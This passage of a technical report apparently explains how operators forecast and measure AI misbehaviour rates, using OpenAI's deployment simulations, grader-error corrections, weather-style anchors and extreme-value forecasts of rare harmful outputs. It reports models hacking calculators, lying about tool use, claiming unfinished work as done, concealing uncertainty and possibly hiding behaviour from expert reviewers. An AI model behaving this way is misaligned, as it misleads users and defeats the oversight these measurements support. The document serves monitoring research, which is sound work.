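To find the source of such errors, Williams and colleagues ran a second simulation after release, in which GPT-5.4 answered prefixes from its own traffic. The model and the mix of conversations are both right in this simulation, so in principle it should reproduce the production rate. Any remaining gap between this simulation and production is *environment error*, which comes from differences between the simulated and real surroundings, such as tools that behave differently. The gap between the two simulations is *prefix error*, which comes from using the old model's conversations.

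Environment error dominated the largest misses. Without it, the largest remaining error would have been about 2.5-fold. The team suspects the environment error arose mainly because it generated the replies with different software from the software that serves ChatGPT, a problem it says it has since fixed.

This is better than the reverse, because engineers can repair a simulator but can't know what users will ask next month. The finding comes from only one release, though, and from models that people were using in broadly similar ways. Williams and colleagues caution that it does not show the method would still work after a sudden jump in what a model can do.

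A method can also detect that a behaviour exists but misestimate its rate. The team found that its automated search would have caught calculator hacking in a simulation before the release of GPT-5.1, but the same method's estimate of the behaviour's frequency was later off by a factor of 21.

### Simulating agents and their tools

Tools are the hardest part of the environment to reproduce. A coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls in one task, and many of them read or change files and services outside the conversation. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm the operator wants to forecast.

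Williams and colleagues used another language model to simulate the tools' responses. They tested this on about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI employees had given to Codex, the company's coding agent. A judge model was shown a real and a simulated ending of the same task and asked to pick the real one. At first it picked the simulated ending 11.6 percent of the time. This rose to 49.5 percent, where 50 percent is chance, after the team gave the tool simulator the original conversation, the code as it stood at the time, past tool responses and read-only access to network services. Simulating GPT-5.4 on its own coding traffic then gave misbehaviour rates close to the real ones.

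OpenAI has used the method for later releases. Its *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) calls the pipeline "still experimental" and acknowledges "sometimes significant biases". OpenAI could see these biases because simulated GPT-5.4 traffic still did not match real GPT-5.4 traffic in ChatGPT. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that simulation of GPT-5.6 Sol pointed to more misbehaviour than before, though still at a low rate.

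For the next model, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) instead forecast a drop in serious misbehaviour. The company replayed 54,218 internal coding tasks through both Sol and Astra. Its monitor flagged serious misbehaviour in 73 of Sol's runs and 34 of Astra's, a drop of 53 percent, but counts this small would fit a true drop of anywhere from about 30 to 70 percent. The simulated endings fooled the judge 42.6 percent of the time, so the simulation was good but not perfect. OpenAI published the forecast on the day of release, before it could be checked against an outcome.

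### Change within a deployment

Both GPT-5.4 forecasts relied on GPT-5.2 traffic from 11 December to 31 January, but the team measured GPT-5.4 from 12 to 26 March, so the persistence forecast used data that was at least 40 days old. This delay matters because the rate in a typical category changes more within a deployment than between models. The change between models was larger only for the most changeable quarter of categories.

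If much of this variation is real and lasts longer than a week or two, an operator who updates the estimate every week would have a stronger persistence forecast than the study's. Williams and colleagues suggest that simulation might likewise have worked better if it had replayed only the most recent conversations instead of sampling from the whole deployment, but they did not test this. A longer window, however, contains more rare situations and depends less on the season.

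The variation also limits how useful a simulation is after release. While the model is fixed, the rate can change only through the mix of conversations and the operator's adjustments. Replaying last week's conversations would only re-estimate last week's rate, which the operator has already estimated directly. Simulation is useful when the operator is about to change something, such as the model, its system prompt or its tools. Between such changes, the operator will usually have to forecast by persistence, carrying the latest rate forward with an allowance for drift.

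### Forecasts from public conversations

An outside auditor has no access to production traffic but might replay public conversations instead. WildChat contains a million conversations that users of a free chatbot, running on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, agreed to share between April 2023 and May 2024. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 of them through GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4.

The forecasts had an average error of 2.44-fold, compared with 1.75-fold for forecasts from recent production traffic. They were right 63.9 percent of the time about which of two models would misbehave more often in a given category, compared with 50 percent for guessing. This signal is weak, but the conversations it comes from are two to three years old and began with much less capable models.

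*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) examined the same approach with five OpenAI models. The WildChat rates correlated with the production rates at 0.65, and 95 percent of the forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the production rate. WildChat did reveal calculator hacking in GPT-5.1, at a rate similar to the one in production, even though the original conversations could not have contained anything like it.

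The forecasts were much worse for six behaviours connected to tools and longer tasks, such as a model claiming to have finished work it had not. Sheahan and Carroll report errors about 37 times as large as those in the other categories, though this is hard to reconcile with the average error of 3.6-fold they give for all misalignment categories. Larger errors for these behaviours are still plausible, because about two thirds of the conversations in their sample had at most two user messages, and 3 percent consisted of a single greeting. Such short conversations give a model little opportunity to misreport a long task.

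Auditors also usually can't see a model's private reasoning, which OpenAI's graders use to judge whether the model was deceptive. Hiding the reasoning from the grader only raised the average error on misalignment categories from 3.6-fold to 4.0-fold, but it roughly tripled the error for concealed uncertainty. An auditor would therefore need to give a WildChat forecast a wide error range, and a very wide one for some behaviours.

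### Merging persistence with simulation

Persistence and simulation often fail in different cases. Persistence did not predict the threefold rise in lying about tools, and simulation did not predict that the rate of fabricated facts would stay high. A weighted average of the two might therefore be more accurate than either, just as an analysis can be more accurate than the forecast or the observation it combines. Williams and colleagues did not test this inference.

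Their GPT-5.4 figures give a rough idea of what averaging would achieve. The gain formula for merging a forecast with an observation assumes independent errors, but the errors of these two forecasts have a correlation of about 0.63 on the log scale. For forecasts with squared errors P and S, and an average product of errors C, the best weight for the second forecast is

```
w = (P − C) / (P + S − 2C)
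```

Here P is about 0.58 for persistence, S is about 0.75 for simulation and C is about 0.42. The best weight for simulation is then 0.32, which gives the average a typical error of 2.07-fold, compared with 2.14-fold for persistence alone and 2.38-fold for simulation alone. The gain over persistence is very small, even though the weight was chosen after seeing the results.

The weight is also unstable. Leaving out calculator hacking, one of the 20 categories, moves it from 0.32 to 0.84, which changes whether the operator should mostly trust persistence or mostly trust simulation. The average is then barely better than simulation alone. Settling the weights would take many more releases, and the simulator would probably have changed by then.

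An operator who treated the errors as independent would also be overconfident. The usual formula would give a typical error of about 1.8-fold for the merged forecast, but the actual error was about 2.1-fold.

Some of the dependence is unavoidable, because both forecasts miss whatever is new about the coming weeks. Some also comes from measurement, because the same graders label the old model's traffic, the simulated replies and the new model's traffic. A grader that misses half the cases of some behaviour halves all three measured rates, and averaging cannot remove that error. Errors in preparing the data can spread in the same way. OpenAI suspects that removing personal details from conversations causes false alarms for fabricated facts, possibly more for one model than for another.

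Another way to combine the two methods is to take the level from production and only the change from simulation. Harassment shows why this might help. Simulation gave a rate of 37.6 per 100,000 for GPT-5.2 and predicted 36.5 for GPT-5.4, a drop of 3 percent. Both rates were too low, so comparing the 36.5 with the 56.0 measured in production for GPT-5.2 would have wrongly suggested a large improvement. Applying the 3 percent drop to the production rate instead gives 54, much closer to the 63.4 measured for GPT-5.4. However, this method removes only the part of the environment error that both models share, and over the eight categories in the table above it would have done slightly better than plain simulation for two releases and slightly worse for one.

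Either way, the merged forecast needs an error range, and the study provides only single numbers. An operator could estimate the range from past errors, but a bell curve would fit them poorly. One forecast in 20 missed by 21-fold. If half of all errors are below 1.5-fold, a bell curve on the log scale would place a miss that large five standard deviations from the center, where fewer than one in a million forecasts should fall.

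Even so, the cycle can recover quickly from such a miss. Suppose an operator starts with the forecast of 1.7 for calculator hacking and an error range based on the median error, then samples 100,000 replies a week and finds 35 cases each time. With the grader error and drift from the worked example, the estimate rises to about 19 after one week and about 27 after two. This works only if no quality-control rule rejects the first measurement, which would differ from the forecast by about 4.5 times the expected amount.

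The choice of forecast model matters most before release and in the first weeks after it, when there are few or no measurements of the new system. After that, a steady supply of good measurements can make up for a poor forecast.

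## What production measurements can and cannot show

To rely on measurements, an operator has to know how wrong they are likely to be and in which direction, which is the second of the six conditions. A language-model grader doesn't meet this condition on its own, but regular checks by people bring it close to doing so for behaviours that occur dozens of times in 100,000 conversations. For much rarer behaviours there is almost nothing to count, so the operator has to extrapolate.

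### From the true rate to the number of flags

The observation operator for a misbehaviour rate gives the expected number of flags for a given true rate. It depends on the grader's *sensitivity*, the share of real cases it flags, and its *specificity*, the share of clean conversations it doesn't flag.

```
flag rate = sensitivity × true rate
          + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)
```

Suppose the true rate is 64 per 100,000 conversations, the estimate from the worked update. A grader with a sensitivity of 0.8 and a specificity of 0.9995 flags about 51 of the 64 real cases and about 50 of the 99,936 clean conversations, for a total of 101. If the specificity slips to 0.999, the false flags double to 100 and the total rises to 151. The operator then sees about 50% more flags even though the assistant hasn't changed.

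Both specificities are high, but not high enough here, because clean conversations outnumber real cases by more than 1,500 to one. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem at Pinterest, which has used a language model for over a year to estimate daily how much of what users see breaks its rules. Pinterest measures platform content rather than an AI system's behaviour, but its system is a close working example of the observing half of the cycle. At a true rate of 0.1 percent, a false positive rate of 0.1 percent makes about half of all detections false. Missed cases distort the count less, since a grader that misses a fifth of real cases lowers the count by at most a fifth. Pinterest therefore tunes its labelling prompts mainly to avoid false positives.

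The formula also assumes that the graded conversations represent all the others. OpenAI's production figures leave out business accounts, temporary chats and several other kinds of traffic. Suppose an operator can't grade a quarter of all conversations, and the assistant misbehaves three times as often in those. The overall rate is then 96 per 100,000 instead of the 64 measured in the graded conversations, and sampling more of the other three quarters wouldn't reveal the difference. The measured trend could still be right if the ungraded share and its relative rate stay constant, but a change in privacy settings could alter both.

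The graders that Williams and colleagues used label only the final reply in each sampled excerpt, so their rates are per reply. In a conversation with ten replies, the chance of at least one case could be up to ten times as high. If the forecast is a rate per conversation and the measurement is a rate per reply, the observation operator must convert between them.

### Correcting for an imperfect grader

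The operator wants to go the other way, from flags to the true rate. Write θ for the true rate, p for the flag rate, r for the sensitivity and f for the false positive rate, which is 1 minus the specificity. Then:

```
p = r × θ + f × (1 − θ)
p = f + (r − f) × θ
θ = (p − f) / (r − f)
```

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) describes it for language-model judges. In the example, the correction converts 101 flags back to a rate of 64. It would convert the 70 flags from the worked update to a rate of only 25, far outside the factor of 1.3 the operator allowed for grader error.

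The correction depends on accurate values of r and f. If the specificity has fallen to 0.999 and the operator still uses 0.9995, the 151 flags give a corrected rate of 126, so the estimate doubles when flags have risen by only half.

People have to label examples to estimate r and f, and those estimates have errors of their own. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give a variance that includes them:

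```
variance of θ = [ p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² f(1 − f)/m₀ + θ² r(1 − r)/m₁ ] / (r − f)²
```

Here n is the number of graded conversations, m₀ is the number of conversations that humans labelled clean, and m₁ is the number of conversations that humans labelled real cases. The table applies the formula to the example, with invented sample sizes.

| Source of error | Sample | Standard deviation per 100,000 |
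| --- | --- | --- |
| Sampling of traffic | 100,000 graded conversations | 13 |
| False positive rate | 10,000 labelled clean conversations | 28 |
| Sensitivity | 100 labelled real cases | 3 |
| All three together | | 31 |

The estimate is therefore 64 plus or minus 31. Grading unlimited traffic would only reduce the 31 to 28. Most of the error comes from the false positive rate, because 10,000 clean conversations contain only about five false flags, too few to estimate the rate well.

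For a rare behaviour, it is much more efficient to have people check the flags. They would confirm about 51 of the 101, and dividing by the sensitivity of 0.8 gives 64 again. The operator doesn't need to know the specificity, and the standard deviation falls to about 10 after a hundred labels instead of ten thousand. But checking flags doesn't find the 13 real cases that weren't flagged, which are scattered among almost 100,000 conversations, about one in every 7,800. To estimate sensitivity, the operator has to use cases found in some other way, which may be easier or harder to spot than those in live traffic.

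Pinterest's sampling method could help find some of them. It samples more heavily from items that a separate model scores as risky, then weights each sampled item to cancel its higher chance of selection. In three policy areas, this raised the share of violations in the sample 6-fold to 11-fold without biasing the estimate.

Lee and colleagues tested the correction in simulations with a judge whose sensitivity was 0.9 and specificity 0.7. Intervals based on the raw scores almost never contained the true value, while the corrected 95 percent intervals contained it about 95 percent of the time. The correction also worked when the true rate differed between the labelled examples and the test data, as long as the judge's error rates stayed the same. An assimilation cycle needs this property because it tracks a rate that changes over time. Prediction-powered inference, a popular alternative that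 adjusts the raw score by the judge's average error on labelled examples, became biased in the same test.

An LLM judge's error rates can change when the model it judges changes. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, had two judges mark two models' answers to biology questions. Gemma 3's true accuracy was 4.8 percentage points higher than Qwen 2.5's. The raw scores put it about 12 points lower, and correcting both models with one shared set of error rates put it 22 to 33 points lower, with error ranges that excluded zero. The judges were much worse at marking Gemma 3's answers, and the shared correction magnified the effect of that difference. A version of prediction-powered inference with labelled examples from each model correctly put Gemma 3 ahead but overstated its lead, at 13 to 15 points.

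Correct answers to exam questions are common and misbehaviour is rare, so the size of these errors doesn't carry over to a chat assistant. But an operator releasing a new model still can't assume that the grader's error rates measured on the old model's replies hold for the new model's, even if the grader hasn't changed.

Fiedler suggests checking Youden's J (sensitivity plus specificity minus 1) before trusting a corrected estimate. For a rare behaviour, J barely changes when the number of false flags does. In the example, it falls only from 0.7995 to 0.7990 when the false flags double. Pinterest's rule of thumb, which is to apply the correction once the false positive rate reaches about a tenth of the measured rate, suits rare events better. In the example, the false positive rate is about half the measured rate.

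### Noise and lasting bias

The worked update allowed for a grader error of a factor of 1.3 and treated it as fresh noise each week. If it is really the same error every week, averaging doesn't remove it. For the average of n weekly measurements of a constant rate, the variance on the log scale is:

```
fresh grader error each week      (0.014 + 0.069) / n
same grader error every week       0.014 / n + 0.069
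```

After 26 weeks, the uncertainty is a factor of 1.06 under the first formula and 1.3 under the second. A filter that assumes the first formula will report 1.06, and its error range will narrow every week even though its estimate stays about as wrong as it was at the start.

Allowing for drift reduces the filter's overconfidence but doesn't eliminate it. With the value of Q from the worked update, the filter's stated uncertainty settles at a factor of about 1.23. If the grader were consistently off by a factor of 1.3, the typical real error would be a factor of about 1.35.

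Larger samples have the same limit. Dobi and colleagues report that in many policy areas, labelling quality and shifts in topic cause more of the day-to-day variation than sampling does, and that extra labels in those areas don't make the figures more trustworthy. With 10,000 to 100,000 labels a day, Pinterest can typically detect week-to-week changes of 5 to 6.5 percent. The drop in specificity from 0.9995 to 0.999 would look like a change of about 50 percent.

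One remedy is to add the grader's bias to the state as a second unknown, with its own uncertainty, so that the filter estimates it along with the misbehaviour rate. Dee, in *Bias and data assimilation*, calls such methods "bias-aware". Their error ranges are reliable only if the data contain some information that distinguishes the two unknowns.

### Why the innovations cannot tell which side is biased

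The average innovation equals the bias of the observations minus the bias of the forecast, once both are in the same units. Dee points out that this gives one equation for two unknowns, so there is no general way to find the source of a bias from innovations alone.

Suppose the forecast implies 101 flags a week and the grader produces 151. A true rate of 126 with an unchanged grader would explain this, but so would an unchanged true rate of 64 with a grader specificity of 0.999, or many mixtures of the two. Another month of the same data would not distinguish between these explanations. If the forecast is "no change", the discrepancy disappears after a few weeks because the estimate moves to the new level, whether or not that level is correct.

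Changes in the measuring schedule can mislead too. In one of Dee's illustrations, accurate observations repeatedly correct a model that drifts upwards. The average error falls from 0.21 to 0.11 when the observations are more frequent, so a denser observing network can look like a change in climate. Similarly, if an operator's forecast model is biased upwards, the estimated misbehaviour rate could fall merely because the operator switches from monthly to weekly grading.

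Correcting for the wrong source of bias makes the estimate worse. If the operator decides that the grader has become less accurate and subtracts 50 more flags a week, when in fact the assistant has got worse, the correction hides the deterioration. Dee suggests that when the source of a known bias is uncertain, leaving it uncorrected may be safest. For an operator, that would mean publishing a wider error range instead of an adjusted rate.

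Weather centres correct many satellite readings automatically. Dee describes a satellite instrument whose readings in one channel shifted abruptly in November 1986, possibly because of solar flares. The assimilation system first rejected most of the readings, then estimated the new bias from the rest and readmitted the data over the next few days. This worked because the system had plenty of other information about the same air. With a single grader and no other information, the same automatic correction could remove a real jump in misbehaviour as if it were a fault in the grader.

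That other information has to include *anchor observations*, which forecasters trust enough not to correct automatically. *The effective use of anchor observations in variational bias correction* (Francis, Fowler and colleagues, 2023) gives two main examples, weather balloons and radio occultation, a satellite technique that measures how the atmosphere bends radio signals. Without anchors, the automatic correction gradually pulls the other observations towards the forecast model's bias. In theory and in experiments with a simplified 40-variable model of the atmosphere, anchors worked best when they were precise and measured the same quantities as the instruments being corrected.

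For a chat assistant, the natural anchor is a sample of expert-labelled conversations. The results of Francis and colleagues suggest that it should cover the same behaviour and the same kind of traffic as the grader. The fixed set of old items that *Who Drifted* recommends will reveal a change in the grader, but not whether an unchanged grader grades a new model's replies poorly, so the operator also needs fresh labels from current traffic. Pinterest does both, sending a random part of each day's sample to human reviewers and regularly retesting the labeller on a reference set labelled by policy experts. When an alert fires, Pinterest labels the same items again, and experts check the most influential positives before anyone accepts the change as real.

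An anchor of this kind can be small. If the assistant caused the rise to 151 flags, about 101 of them are real cases, compared with about 51 if the grader caused it. Experts checking 40 randomly chosen flags would confirm about 27 in the first case and about 14 in the second, and sampling variation would rarely be large enough to hide that difference.

Anchors also have errors. Sunlight warms the thermometers on weather balloons, so weather services correct the readings before using them. In Pinterest's tests, the majority vote of three human reviewers differed measurably from a single review. Experts can also miss what a model deliberately conceals.

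### Reanalysis and changing test harnesses

Weather services keep improving their assimilation systems, so their archived analyses mix changes in the weather with changes in the method. A *reanalysis* removes the changes in method by running one fixed system over decades of old observations. ECMWF's current reanalysis, ERA5, goes back to 1940.

An operator can do the same by regrading stored conversations with one grader. If the old grader found 101 flags in a week in March and the new one finds 151 in the same conversations, the change of grader accounts for a rise of that size. This is easier than in meteorology in one respect, because a stored conversation is a full record of what the assistant wrote and a better grader can examine it years later, whereas meteorologists cannot collect modern satellite measurements of the weather in 1975. Privacy rules that require deletion are a more likely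 obstacle. Pinterest keeps its sampled items for a limited time, records which version of the labeller produced each label, and periodically relabels old days to keep the series comparable.

Observations can be inconsistent over time even when the method for analysing them is fixed. Compared with balloon readings from the lower stratosphere, ERA-40, an earlier ECMWF reanalysis, shows a jump of about 1°C in 1975 and 1976, which Dee attributes to a faulty correction to one satellite's data. The same record shows a warming of 0.65°C per decade from 1989 to 2001, which researchers have traced to excessive tropical rain in the model as it took in more humidity data. For a chat assistant, the equivalent would be a new privacy setting that changes which conversations the operator may store, or a new tool whose activity the transcript doesn't show. Regrading can't correct for either change. It also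 doesn't help if the single grader makes different errors on old and new models, as Fiedler's judges did.

Pre-release tests have the same problem. A *test harness* is the set of scenarios, software and graders used to run an evaluation. In Anthropic's model cards, the documents that accompany its releases, newer harnesses have consistently scored the same Claude model higher for misaligned behaviour. The older models' scores showed no sign of levelling off from the 4.5 to the 4.8 series, though a longer series might show it. Suppose a developer reports 2 percent for one model and then 3 percent for its successor on a newer harness. If the older model also scores 3 percent on the newer harness, the apparent deterioration comes from the change of harness.

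The scores alone don't show whether the newer harnesses detect real misbehaviour that the older ones missed, raise more false alarms or set harder scenarios. To find out, people would have to label the cases on which two harnesses disagree. If most of the cases that only the newer harness flags are real, the earlier figures were too low, and the latest figure is probably too low too, since the harnesses are still improving. Rerunning a harness also requires access to the old model, while regrading production traffic requires only the transcripts.

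### Behaviours too rare to count

If an operator checks n conversations perfectly and finds no failures, the true rate p could still be as high as the value at which such luck has a 5 percent chance:

```
(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05,   so   p ≈ 3 / n
```

If a grader finds no failures in a million conversations, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3 per million at 95 percent confidence, or 3.7 per million if the grader misses one failure in five. At 3 per million, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have 300 failures a day.

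Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations. A sample of one million has about a 10 percent chance of including it, and the operator would need about 30 million conversations for a 95 percent chance of seeing it at least once. They set their threshold for detecting new kinds of misbehaviour at about 3 per 100,000 and found no new kind with GPT-5.4, but this is weak evidence about anything rarer. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) makes the same point about deployment simulation, which loses resolution as events become rare.

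False positives make it hard to confirm even that there were no failures. A detector with a specificity of 0.9995 flags 500 of every million clean conversations, and experts have to reject all 500 flags. Counts of zero or one also barely move the filter's estimate from what the operator believed beforehand, because both are likely under a wide range of true failure rates.

Williams and colleagues propose sampling more heavily where failures are likely and then correcting for the oversampling, much as Pinterest does. This works if the operator knows roughly where failures are likely.

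### Extrapolating from the riskiest queries

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, found a way to forecast failures that have not yet occurred in testing. A model that refuses a harmful request a hundred times may still have a small chance of complying the next time. They call this chance the query's *elicitation probability*. It differs from query to query, and most of the risk often comes from the few queries where it is highest. The method extrapolates from those:

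1. Draw a set of test queries from the traffic expected after release.
2. Estimate each query's elicitation probability p, by sampling many replies or by calculating the probability of one particular harmful output.
3. Convert each p to a score, −log(−log p).
4. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line that relates each score to the log of the share of queries scoring at least that high.
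5. Extend the line to the share 1/n to forecast the riskiest of n queries.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, these values follow one of three kinds of distribution. The method assumes the Gumbel kind, whose upper tail is straight on these axes, so each tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies log p by the same fraction. For example, if p is one in a million for the riskiest of 100 queries and one in 10,000 for the riskiest of 1,000, log p has shrunk by a third. The forecast is then about one in 460 for the riskiest of 10,000 queries and about one in 60 for the riskiest of 100,000.

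Jones and colleagues tested the method on Claude models with requests about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They also tested it with system prompts that might lead a model to choose misaligned answers, such as power-seeking ones, to multiple-choice questions. Versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the requests and system prompts. The baseline in the table fits a bell curve to all the scores, not just the highest ten. The table gives errors as factors, converted from averages on a log scale.

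| Forecast | Extreme-value method | Baseline |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Elicitation probability of the riskiest request | 50-fold | 250-fold |
| Share of requests above a risk threshold | 6- to 7-fold | 2,000- to 11,000-fold |
| Chance of at least one harmful output, from 1,000 test requests | 20-fold | 320-fold |
| Share of system prompts that lead to a misaligned choice | 11-fold | 13,000-fold |

These errors are far larger than the median factor of 1.5 for OpenAI's deployment simulation, but that figure covers only behaviours common enough to be counted. Forecasts for the riskiest request were within a factor of ten 72 percent of the time, so a minority of very large errors must account for much of the average error. Forecasting too low is more dangerous than forecasting too high, because it makes a release look safer than it is. The forecasts were too low 34 percent of the time, compared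 with 72 percent for the baseline.

The method assumes that test queries and deployment queries come from the same distribution. This was true in the experiments because both sets came from the same pool. In real deployments, queries shift as users find new uses for a model and attackers change requests that fail. Jones and colleagues did not test such shifts. Their simulated deployments were also at most a thousand times larger than the test sets, because checking a larger forecast would have cost too much. They expect the line to extend to billions of queries, but nobody has shown that it does.

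A grader would also introduce false positives. With a specificity of 0.9995, a completely harmless query would appear to have an elicitation probability of 0.0005, which would hide any smaller probability. Most of the experiments avoided this by calculating the probability of a specific harmful sentence or keyword. This also requires much less sampling, but it misses every other way of giving the same information.

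Later work has mostly tried to estimate the probabilities with less computation. As *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) points out, a successful attack alone doesn't show how probable a failure is. One solution is importance sampling, in which researchers alter the model's internal activations to make an unsafe version, collect harmful replies from that version, and weight each reply by how likely the original model was to produce it. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) sample only from the original model and repeatedly shift effort towards partly written replies that seem more likely to end in the rare event.

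*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) also forecast the risk from unseen queries. It used 25 paraphrases of each of 309 queries, and assigned 30 percent of these 7,725 versions to the test set and 70 percent to the simulated deployment. The deployment was little more than twice the size of the test set, so the result supports the probability estimates more than it supports long extrapolation. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) fine-tuned the model so that extreme-value forecasts of its risk became more accurate. That might help an operator plan, but it doesn't necessarily reduce the number of failures.

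All of these methods still need representative queries. Jones and colleagues suggest using their method for monitoring, by tracking the highest elicitation probability in current traffic as a measure of how close a model is to a failure. An operator could repeat the estimate each week on recent conversations, which would make it less sensitive to changes in what users ask. To combine the estimate with a forecast, the operator would also need its error variance, but the published method gives no error ranges. The only guide so far is the method's record in tests, where errors of tenfold or more were common.

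## How long a prediction stays useful

The third of the six conditions is that information about the system stays useful for longer than it takes to collect. This depends on whether a deviation in the misbehaviour rate fades, persists or grows over the following weeks.

### Skill and its horizon

As a formula, the skill of a forecast at a given lead time (how far ahead it looks) is:

```
skill = 1 − (forecast's mean squared error) / (reference's mean squared error)
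```

A perfect forecast has a skill of 1, one no better than the reference has 0, and one worse than the reference has negative skill. Murphy (1992) explains in *Climatology, persistence, and their linear combination as standards of reference* that the reference is usually either persistence or *climatology*, the long-run average. The *skill-decay horizon* is the lead time at which skill falls below a chosen level.

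Suppose the logarithm of a misbehaviour rate fluctuates around a stable mean, and each week any deviation from the mean shrinks to 90 percent of its size, apart from new random changes. The best forecast for h weeks ahead is the mean plus 0.9ʰ times today's deviation. Its squared error is 1 − 0.81ʰ times that of always forecasting the mean, so its skill against the mean is 0.81ʰ. This skill falls below 0.5 after about 3.3 weeks and below 0.1 after about 11, so the forecast's horizon depends on the threshold chosen.

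The choice of reference matters even more. In the table, the "fading forecast" is the best forecast just described.

| Weeks ahead | Fading forecast against the mean | Persistence against the mean | Fading forecast against persistence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.05 |
| 4 | 0.43 | 0.31 | 0.17 |
| 8 | 0.19 | −0.14 | 0.28 |
| 12 | 0.08 | −0.44 | 0.36 |

Persistence is almost as good as the best forecast one week ahead, but after about 6.6 weeks it is worse than the long-run mean. In the last column, skill rises with lead time because persistence deteriorates faster than the forecast does. An operator who reported only that column would make the forecast appear to improve with lead time. Murphy's title names a third reference, a weighted combination of climatology and persistence. The fading forecast is such a combination, so its skill against the best version of that reference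 is zero at every lead time.

These figures assume that the operator knows today's rate exactly. If the analysis captures only 80 percent of the variance, every value in the first column shrinks by a fifth, and the horizon at 0.5 falls from 3.3 weeks to 2.2. Spending two weeks on grading shortens the horizon more, from 3.3 weeks to 1.3. OpenAI's persistence forecast for GPT-5.4 used data at least 40 days old, and at 40 days the skill in this example would be 0.30.

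### Rates with no stable mean

The worked update assumed a different kind of change, a *random walk*, in which the rate drifts by a factor of about 1.25 each week and nothing pulls it back. A random walk has no long-run mean to use as a reference, and persistence is the best possible forecast, so no method can beat persistence at any lead time.

The operator then has to set the horizon by the largest error they can tolerate. On the log scale, the variance starts at 0.044, where the filter settles, and grows by 0.05 a week, so the forecast is uncertain by a factor of 2 after about nine weeks. Knowing today's rate perfectly would add less than one week, because nearly all the uncertainty comes from changes that haven't happened yet.

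A rate that returns to its mean and a rate that wanders look much alike over a few weeks. If the true weekly carry-over is 0.9, an estimate from a year of weekly measurements has a standard error of about 0.06, so an operator could easily estimate 0.84 or 0.96. The horizon at 0.5 would then be 2.0 weeks or 8.5 weeks. The operator also couldn't rule out a carry-over of 1, which would make the rate a random walk.

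### How quickly test scores go out of date

*LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (Thomas, Block and Goldblum, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on how measurements of language models age. They collected 12 datasets of dated items, including news questions, patents, court cases and software vulnerability reports, and scored 13 open models with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters on them. They also scored six of these, all Qwen3 models, with step-by-step reasoning switched on, for a total of 19 model configurations.

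The models stayed fixed and only the dates of the items changed. A model's scores on patents from 2015, 2016 and so on form a time series, and the team predicted each score using only the earlier ones. The table gives the mean absolute error in points, where a perfect score is 100. Chronos-2 is a general-purpose neural network for forecasting time series.

| Forecast | Next year's score | Next month's score |
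| --- | --- | --- |
| Average of all earlier scores | 3.08 | 2.16 |
| Linear trend | 2.76 | 1.53 |
| Exponential smoothing | 2.09 | 1.37 |
| Persistence | 2.00 | 1.74 |
| Chronos-2 | 1.94 | 1.34 |

The first row shows the usual practice, since a benchmark normally pools items of all ages into one score. Compared with this pooled average, persistence reduced absolute error by 35 percent for yearly forecasts and 20 percent for monthly ones. The skill formula uses squared errors, so these reductions correspond to a skill of about 0.58 and 0.36 against the pooled average if both forecasts' error distributions have the same shape.

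Exponential smoothing had about a fifth less error than persistence for monthly forecasts, but slightly more for yearly ones. This is probably because a month contains fewer items than a year, so its score is noisier and the gain should be smaller. An operator with weekly counts of a rare behaviour is probably closer to the monthly case.

Prediction errors rose steadily as scores aged from one to eight years in the yearly data, and from one to 48 months in the monthly data. Scores did not suddenly become useless at any age. The largest errors grew most, and the error that only a tenth of forecasts exceeded rose by 2.5 points over 48 months. Thomas and colleagues also tested two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna. Both did better on more recent news questions and worse at matching citations in more recent scientific papers, but on both tasks the latest year's score was the best single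 predictor of the next year's score.

Scores became outdated faster on LiveCodeBench, a coding benchmark that keeps adding new problems. The team used public results for 28 models on 1,055 problems from May 2023 to April 2025. With related models grouped into 20 families, a score differed from the score one month later by 8.2 points on average, and from the score 12 months later by 18.7 points. Persistence, which predicts that the latest score will repeat, had an error 45 percent smaller than that of the pooled average, and no method in the comparison had a smaller error.

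Memorised answers explain little of persistence's advantage. The models may have seen the older problems in training, which would make their scores drop on problems published after their training data ended. But when the team used only those later problems, both for the forecasts and for the scores they predicted, persistence still reduced the error by 39 percent.

Much of what persistence tracks seems to be the difficulty of the material. In the monthly data, most of its advantage came from errors that all 19 models shared. When Thomas and colleagues removed the shared part, the reduction fell from 20 percent to 3 percent. Persistence did not help choose next month's best model, because a shift that affects every model equally leaves their order unchanged. But an operator forecasting one assistant's rate needs the shared part as much as the rest.

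The study varied the date of the test material for fixed models and measured correct answers. It did not follow misbehaviour in a live deployment, where users adapt and the operator rewrites the system prompt. There is less evidence from deployments, and it is mixed. OpenAI's rates typically changed more within a deployment than between models, yet two- to three-year-old WildChat conversations still provided some information about current models. There seems to be no published curve showing how the skill of a misbehaviour forecast declines with lead time.

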